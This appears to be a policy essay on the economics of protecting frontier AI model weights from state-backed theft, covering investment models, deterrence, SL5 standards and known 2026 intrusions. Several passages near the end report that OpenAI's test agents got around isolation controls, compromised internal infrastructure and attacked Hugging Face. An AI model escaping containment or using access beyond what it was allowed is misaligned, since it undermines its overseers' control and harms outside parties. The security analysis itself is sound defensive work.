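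The SL5 draft includes measures that would slow a developer's work. Staff could use the network only from specially built rooms, without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because enclaves in different buildings could exchange large amounts of data only on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem as an open question and ask for other solutions.

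Their plan reduces the cost by delaying most of it. A developer would start now on whatever takes years, such as buildings and chips, and be able to switch on the full set of restrictions within six months. The restrictions would slow its work only once it had a model that justified them. They also expect a developer whose AI does most of its research to get less of its value from customers, which would make isolation less expensive.

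### The 37 per cent rule

The procedure ranks defences but does not show when to stop buying them. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the best-known answer. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and *S* the chance after it spends *z*. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The company then gains:

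net benefit = (v − S)L − z

A developer should spend on security until another dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of the breach probability function *S*, this amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of *vL*, the expected loss without that spending. In most cases it is well below that.

Suppose someone is certain to attack the hypothetical developer, the attack has a 50% chance of success, and a theft would cost the company $200 million. Without further spending on defences, the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that spending $10 million would halve the chance of success and spending $30 million in total would cut it to a quarter of its original level. This pattern fits one of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions, and it implies that the company should spend about $22 million.

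Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting, because a company can spend heavily and barely reduce the risk. Their example was news that a company is trying to sell one of its businesses, which too many people could leak. Research ideas at an AI developer are similar. Brundage thinks it will be too costly to protect most of them and would concentrate on protecting weights.

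The 37 per cent limit depends on several assumptions. The company already has some security, so new spending has no fixed cost, and each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company cares only about average outcomes and cannot affect the chance that someone attacks. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the figure does not apply to a model that a state could turn into a weapon.

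They left open whether the limit held for every function that met their formal conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not. For threats that a company can remove completely by spending enough, he found functions that meet the conditions but make the best spending close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical requirement about smoothness, the best spending came close to 100 per cent.

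Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved that the 37 per cent limit holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In Willemson's cases, the final dollars remove the largest percentage. Isolating a network may work the same way, because an attacker can still try the tenth connection after the other nine are closed. A developer deciding whether to build a weight enclave should therefore not treat 37 per cent as a limit.

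### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb's attacker does not react to the defence. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add one who does. The attacker gains *G* from a success, pays *c* for each attempt, and chooses the number of attempts that brings in the most on average. If each attempt succeeds with chance *s*, attacking is not worthwhile once *s* falls to:

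s = 1 − e^(−c/G)

Ebel and Mitra call the spending a defender needs to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence". On the insider route, each attempt costs the state $13.6 million, including the risk of being named. The table applies their formulas to a model worth $167 million.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts the state would pay for | Chance that the state gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
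| 70% | 2.2 | 93% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 88% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 63% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 23% |
| 8% or less | None | None |

Initial improvements in security make the state try more often. Cutting each attempt's chance of success from 70 to 20 per cent doubles the number of attempts and still leaves the state more likely than not to succeed overall. Most of the benefit comes from the further cut from 20 to 8 per cent.

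So a defender may do best by spending enough to stop attacks altogether or by spending little or nothing extra, and a small change in its situation can change which is better. Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model gives. They assume that the attacker knows its exact odds of success and cares only about its average gain, which may not be true of real states. The chance of success at which attacks stop also depends on how much the AI model is worth to the attacker. If it were worth $667 million to the state, the developer would have to reduce that chance to 2 per cent.

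### Why a developer spends too little

The developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million if someone stole its weights, so it spent $22 million on defences, which left an attacker a 16 per cent chance of success. If the same theft would cost everyone else another $1.8 billion, through attacks made with the stolen model or the loss of a national lead, the best spending against the full $2 billion loss is $90 million, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent. The developer calculated correctly for its own losses, and it has no commercial reason to spend the extra $68 million because the benefit goes to other people.

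Secrecy can widen the difference. Brundage points out that a theft the public never learns about may harm customers and national security without any consequences for the company. Competition can widen it too, since a developer that slows down alone may lose business to its competitors.

If a developer's defences only lead a state to steal an equally good model from a competitor, the developer gains but the public does not. Companies could then spend heavily to outdo each other on security without making the technology much safer. A remedy should therefore raise the cost of attacking all the leading developers.

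### Who could make up the shortfall

Shared research is the least burdensome remedy. If five developers each need a $20 million tool, they can build it once for $4 million each. Brundage proposes public and philanthropic money for confidential computing, which he said in early 2025 could not handle full-size models. He also proposes tax credits for chip makers that speed it up, and well-documented open-source software that lets employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. But one flaw in shared software could expose every developer that uses it.

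Governments can also offer things that developers can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues mention NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories, both normally limited to the government and its contractors. They also doubt that private background checks are good enough against the strongest states. Brundage thinks government security clearances for everyone would not solve this, because so many essential researchers are not citizens. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country could reach SL5 if necessary.

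None of this obliges a developer to use what others provide. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The authorities or industry bodies behind these schemes had concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough protection. The schemes worked less well if they lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, or penalties. The report then compared four options for AI.

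| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government advice and intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

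The ratings are judgements about schemes that don't yet exist for AI, but they fit the example above, since only the legal standard would force a developer to spend the extra $68 million. The standard would also apply to its American competitors, so slowing down would put the developer at less of a disadvantage. Foreign developers would be exempt, so the law would have to take account of lost research time. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to the risk a developer poses, and they warn that strict rules could hurt small firms and American competitiveness.

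The choice of requirements matters as much as the power to enforce them. A rule that listed only software controls could make the hypothetical developer spend tens of millions of dollars without raising the attacker's $19 million cost of using an insider. Mitch and colleagues' legal option combines fixed rules with required results, and includes government break-in tests. To catch this gap, inspectors would also have to test how the company handles its staff and suppliers.

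## Judging whether higher costs ration state operations

Even with all four defences in place, stealing the hypothetical developer's model would cost a state only about a third of the lowest value calculated for it, so a state that compared only cost and value would still attack. Security spending protects this developer against states only if costs well below the model's value also change what states do.

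Higher costs could reduce the number of attempts a state makes, delay a theft, or prevent one for as long as the weights are worth having. People who argue about security against states often have different results in mind, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. For example, an agency that attacks half as many companies may still steal from the one it cares about most.

### Fewer attempts

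The argument that higher costs ration attacks rests mainly on limited staff. A government can raise a spy agency's budget faster than it can train people to break into a well-defended company. A team attacking an AI developer can't attack a foreign ministry at the same time, and the agency also needs staff to translate and read whatever each team collects. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, which implies that they have to choose among targets.

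Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also thinks that the strongest states can compromise almost any target, but that the cost forces them to be selective. He runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022.

A shortage of teams lowers the price at which a state gives up. Let *G* be the value of a successful theft, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *K* what the attempt costs in money, tools and exposure. Let *T* be what the same team would earn on the best operation the agency would otherwise leave undone. The agency attacks only if:

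pG − K > T

If the agency has teams to spare, *T* is zero. For the state that already owns its exploits and would pay its staff anyway, an attempt by the software route costs only the $5.6 million in expected losses calculated earlier. The table shows the chance of success below which that state would leave the developer alone, assuming that a busy team could earn $10 million elsewhere (an invented figure).

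| Value of the theft | Agency with spare teams | Agency whose teams are all busy |
|---|---|---|
| $167 million | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| $667 million | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The hypothetical developer's original software defences let 17 per cent of attempts through. Cutting that to 9 per cent would deter a busy agency that valued the theft at $167 million, even though the attack would still be profitable. If the theft were worth $5 billion, as it might be for a model that a state expected to win it a war, even a busy agency would keep attacking until only about one attempt in 300 succeeded. An agency's limited staff therefore helps most to protect models of moderate value.

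A shortage also rations only the operations that need the scarce resource. Recruiting an insider takes hardly any hackers, so an agency that is short of hackers may use its recruiters instead. AI may also ease the shortage. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face in hours, and cites people familiar with it who said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks.

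### How states use their hackers

The American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 supports the idea that staff are the limit. It showed that the NSA, one of the best-funded agencies of its kind, had infected far more computers than its operators could fully use. The agency was already building a system to control them automatically. But the NSA lacked the staff to use its access, not to gain it, and an agency that can exploit only some of the computers it has infected will start with the most valuable, which might well include an AI developer's.

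The attackers in the 2020 SolarWinds operation were similarly selective. Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to the company's network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed it. The intruders went further into only a small fraction of them, including American government departments. They may have lacked the staff to do more, or held back because each extra victim raised the risk of discovery, but in either case the other organisations were not spared because of their own defences.

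The prices of the Chinese contractor i-Soon show what an agency gives up by attacking a hard target. i-Soon charged $55,000 for access to Vietnam's economy ministry. At that price, the $5 million cost of one software attempt on the hypothetical developer would buy access to about 90 ministries. Few governments want to spy on 90 more ministries, so the value of buying more access falls quickly. i-Soon's prices were also for routine access, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would spend on a target it considered vital.

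State groups seem to prefer cheap methods, such as the Ivanti flaw that a Chinese-linked group exploited after a patch was available. This is good evidence that states choose among targets and tools, but it doesn't show that a state gave up something it badly wanted because it cost too much, since agencies don't publish the operations they abandon. The fall in reported intrusions after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi is equally inconclusive.

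### Attacks that move elsewhere

An attacker who finds one company too expensive to attack may go to another that holds the same secret. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones, used that access to reach others, and took many of the plans. The best-protected contractor could have spent far more on security without making the plans any safer.

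Much weaker attackers can also use this method. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, whose members Ladish describes as not much more than teenagers, got into Nvidia by deceiving people and needed no zero-days. It stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the company, which makes the chips many AI developers depend on. The group also hacked Microsoft and Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses.

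How far a developer's defences push attackers towards its competitors depends on how similar their models are. Suppose a rival's model is two months behind the hypothetical developer's. Stealing the developer's weights would gain a state four months, worth $667 million at the earlier rate, and stealing the rival's would gain it two, worth $333 million. The state would choose the rival's model only if the developer's cost about $333 million more to steal, so raising the cost of stealing the developer's weights from $19 million to $60 million would not change its choice. If the two models were equally good, a difference of $1 million would be enough to make the state choose the cheaper target.

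Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose models. Displacement should therefore be common among the leaders, except when one has an unreleased model far better than the others'. That developer can't rely on its competitors to draw attackers away.

Instead of stealing a model's weights, attackers can also distil the model or use it through a stolen account. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google now regularly sees coordinated campaigns to distil its models, some with more than 100 million prompts. The average price of stolen accounts for services such as Gemini and Claude more than doubled in 2026.

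These campaigns show that attackers often accept something less than the weights, which benefits developers because a distilled copy is worth less to a rival than the original. They don't prove that better security pushed anyone away from the weights, because distillation and stolen accounts would be cheaper regardless.

### Prevention

The argument that security against states is futile is based on the operations states care about most. RAND assumes that the strongest attackers have a budget of up to $1 billion for a single operation, and Stuxnet reportedly cost about that much. At that level, raising the cost of a theft from $19 million to $60 million makes no difference. The state can try every route at once, and if one works, years of successful defence no longer matter.

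Supporters of this view can point to some very important targets that states have breached. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including forms on which applicants for security clearances listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish adds that the theft exposed CIA officers who posed as diplomats, because their names were missing from files where a real diplomat's would have appeared. More recently, Chinese state hackers broke into several large American telecom carriers and reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

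Both kinds of target had money, but neither was hard to attack. The personnel office's own inspectors had criticised its security for years, and American agencies said the hackers who attacked the carriers had used publicly known flaws. These cases show that governments and large companies often protect valuable information poorly, but not what would have happened if the victims had protected it well.

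Iran's Natanz enrichment plant is better evidence, because Stuxnet got in even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect the plant. But those attackers had to get a small program into the plant, while a thief has to get terabytes out of a data centre. The limits on outgoing data described earlier help against the thief but would have done nothing against Stuxnet.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, uses this difference to answer the people he jokingly calls "security doomers." He thinks the right hardware and software could make models much more expensive to steal than to recreate while keeping them useful, because the weights file is so large and few people need to handle it directly.

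He offers two precedents. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, because governments guard the weapons so well that building one is cheaper, or at least safer, than stealing one. The private keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. The second precedent is more relevant to AI, because a developer has to protect its model while customers are using it.

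Neither comparison is exact. Soviet spies took the design of the American atomic bomb without touching a weapon, and a nuclear design is closer to a research idea than to a weights file. Stealing a bomb also means removing it from the building, and its owner will notice that it is gone, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place. The keys are tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, while a large model runs on many chips at once. Brundage answers the last objection by arguing that developers can confine the weights to the data centre and tightly control what leaves it.

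His essay sets a standard for success but doesn't estimate how far developers are from it. If recreating the hypothetical developer's four-month lead costs $667 million, the four defences would have to become about 11 times as effective for theft to cost more. A state without enough chips may be unable to recreate the model at any price, so making theft more expensive than recreation wouldn't deter it.

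Disagreements about whether prevention is possible also depend on what counts as prevention. In an online argument between two people who both took the threat seriously, one defined security against states as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. "Top priority" meant one of a state's three most important cyberattacks that year, roughly the kind of attack RAND's SL5 covers.

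The other, who had worked in formal security, thought this unreachable for a file in daily use. He said RAND's list of threats left out a number of standard spying techniques, and he expected developers to reject the isolation and supplier checks that RAND called for, adopt something weaker and describe it as equivalent. In his view, effective security would more or less shut a developer down, and the lead would pass to whoever did without it. He would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft.

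Some of this is now out of date, since engineers from AI companies helped write the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which includes such measures. No developer has yet shown that it can work under them, so his prediction about what companies will accept remains untested.

The definition is demanding. If the state makes two independent attempts in the two years, each can have at most a 5 to 11 per cent chance of success. If it makes ten, the limit is 1 to 2 per cent. By comparison, the hypothetical developer originally let through 17 per cent of attempts by the software route alone.

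A developer could set an easier target, such as an 80 per cent chance of protecting one model for the four months that its lead lasts. If the risk is constant, that corresponds to only a 26 per cent chance of going two years without a theft. The easier target may be enough for a developer that wants to keep a model from a rival until the model is out of date, but it isn't enough for a model whose misuse could be catastrophic, because a stolen copy stays dangerous until defenders have caught up with it.

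### Delay

A defence that can't prevent a theft may still delay it. Delay has little value if the state only wants one old model, but most states would want continuing access to the newest one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state trying continuously needs a year on average to get in, and then keeps its access. It would have access for about four of the next five years. If better defences raised the average wait to four years, it would have access for about two.

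Delay matters most when a developer expects a dangerous period, such as the months in which its models become able to do most AI research. A state can shorten the delay by running more attempts at once. If each team has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding within a year, four teams working independently have a 53 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. An agency with four spare teams can do this, but one that has to take them off other work may not, so a shortage of staff can delay an operation even when it doesn't stop it.

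Direct evidence about delay is scarce. Investigators can sometimes tell when an intruder first got in, but they rarely learn when the agency started trying. They therefore usually can't distinguish a theft that took three years because of good security from one that a state decided on last month.

### Known intrusions at AI developers

Most publicly known break-ins at AI companies by early December 2026 were criminal. In May the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, put malicious code into open-source packages used worldwide. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral AI confirmed that the attackers had compromised one of its developers' machines and its source-code management system. They took about 5 gigabytes of code and asked $25,000 for nearly 450 repositories. Mistral said that these weren't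 its core repositories and that its research environments were untouched.

The same campaign compromised the machines of two OpenAI employees who had access to a limited set of the company's internal code. The attackers obtained some credentials, and OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates. Although OpenAI had far more to spend on security than most of the campaign's victims, the criminals reached its staff through a supplier it shared with them.

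Criminals also broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first breach, which the company discovered on 6 October, the intruders took billing information and customers' secret credentials. They also reached some partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that later that month someone attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to get into them. A developer gains little from securing its own copy of its weights if a hosting company holds another.

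OpenAI's own agents have also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. They did so after getting around the controls meant to isolate them and before attacking Hugging Face in July, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents were not trying to steal weights for anyone, but if a developer's test agents can escape isolation, an intruder who takes control of one might use it to move through the developer's internal systems.

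There is less evidence about states. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not seen state-backed hackers directly attack frontier models, and attributed the attempts to copy its own models to private companies and researchers. In a report of 8 September quoted by CNN, however, it said AI assets "from model weights to cloud compute quotas" had become high-value targets for espionage, extortion and theft of resources.

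Most of the cases behind the September warning were not at frontier developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Mitchell describes a healthcare case in which extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary AI model and threatened to publish them. The Chinese group may have chosen universities because they were easier to attack than AI companies, which would support the displacement view. It may equally have wanted medical and military research for its own sake. Google also sells security services, so it has some interest in the warning being heard.

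States have also approached people who work near the developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reported in October that the security company Proofpoint had found hackers impersonating well-known figures to approach American policy researchers and then trying to steal access to their cloud accounts. Such phishing costs very little, and it bypasses the defenses developers have paid for on their own networks.

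This record doesn't show that developers have kept states out. Ladish notes that most targets on leaked NSA lists have never appeared in public breach reports, which suggests that victims miss most state operations or keep quiet about them. If one theft in five became public (an invented rate), there would be about a 41 per cent chance that four thefts all stayed secret. The record is equally consistent with states not having tried hard yet because open-weight models and distillation give them most of what they want.

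### What developers say about stopping states

Developers have generally not claimed that they can stop the strongest states. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the companies acknowledged this. Some said they were gradually working towards that ability, and others didn't aspire to it. Anthropic's security standard for its most capable models that year expressly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically.

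In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, secure enough to stop opportunistic criminals but not a determined state. He also guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. For the hypothetical developer that would be $667 million a year, about 15 times the cost of the four defences and equal to the value of its four-month lead. No company would choose to spend that much alone, so if his guess is even roughly right, a developer will reach SL5 only with help or under compulsion. His estimate of where developers stood is old, and by then Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen.

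More recently, Joshua Saxe, who was technical lead for AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew its agents might break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's did, and hadn't taken the basic measures to prevent it. He has since co-founded a security company, so he benefits if developers worry more, but OpenAI also calls for stronger standards in its own account of the incident. It asks governments to require developers, companies that host models and their business customers to secure the systems they control.

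Such requirements would help against criminals, who caused most of the known break-ins. They would deter a state only where the added cost exceeds what it expects to gain. A developer's claim to have reached that point is hard to check unless the developer states the grade of attacker, the period and the chance of failure. Without these details, "state-proof" security could mean a 90 per cent chance of withstanding an OC5 operation for two years, or a 50 per cent chance of withstanding a far weaker one for one year.
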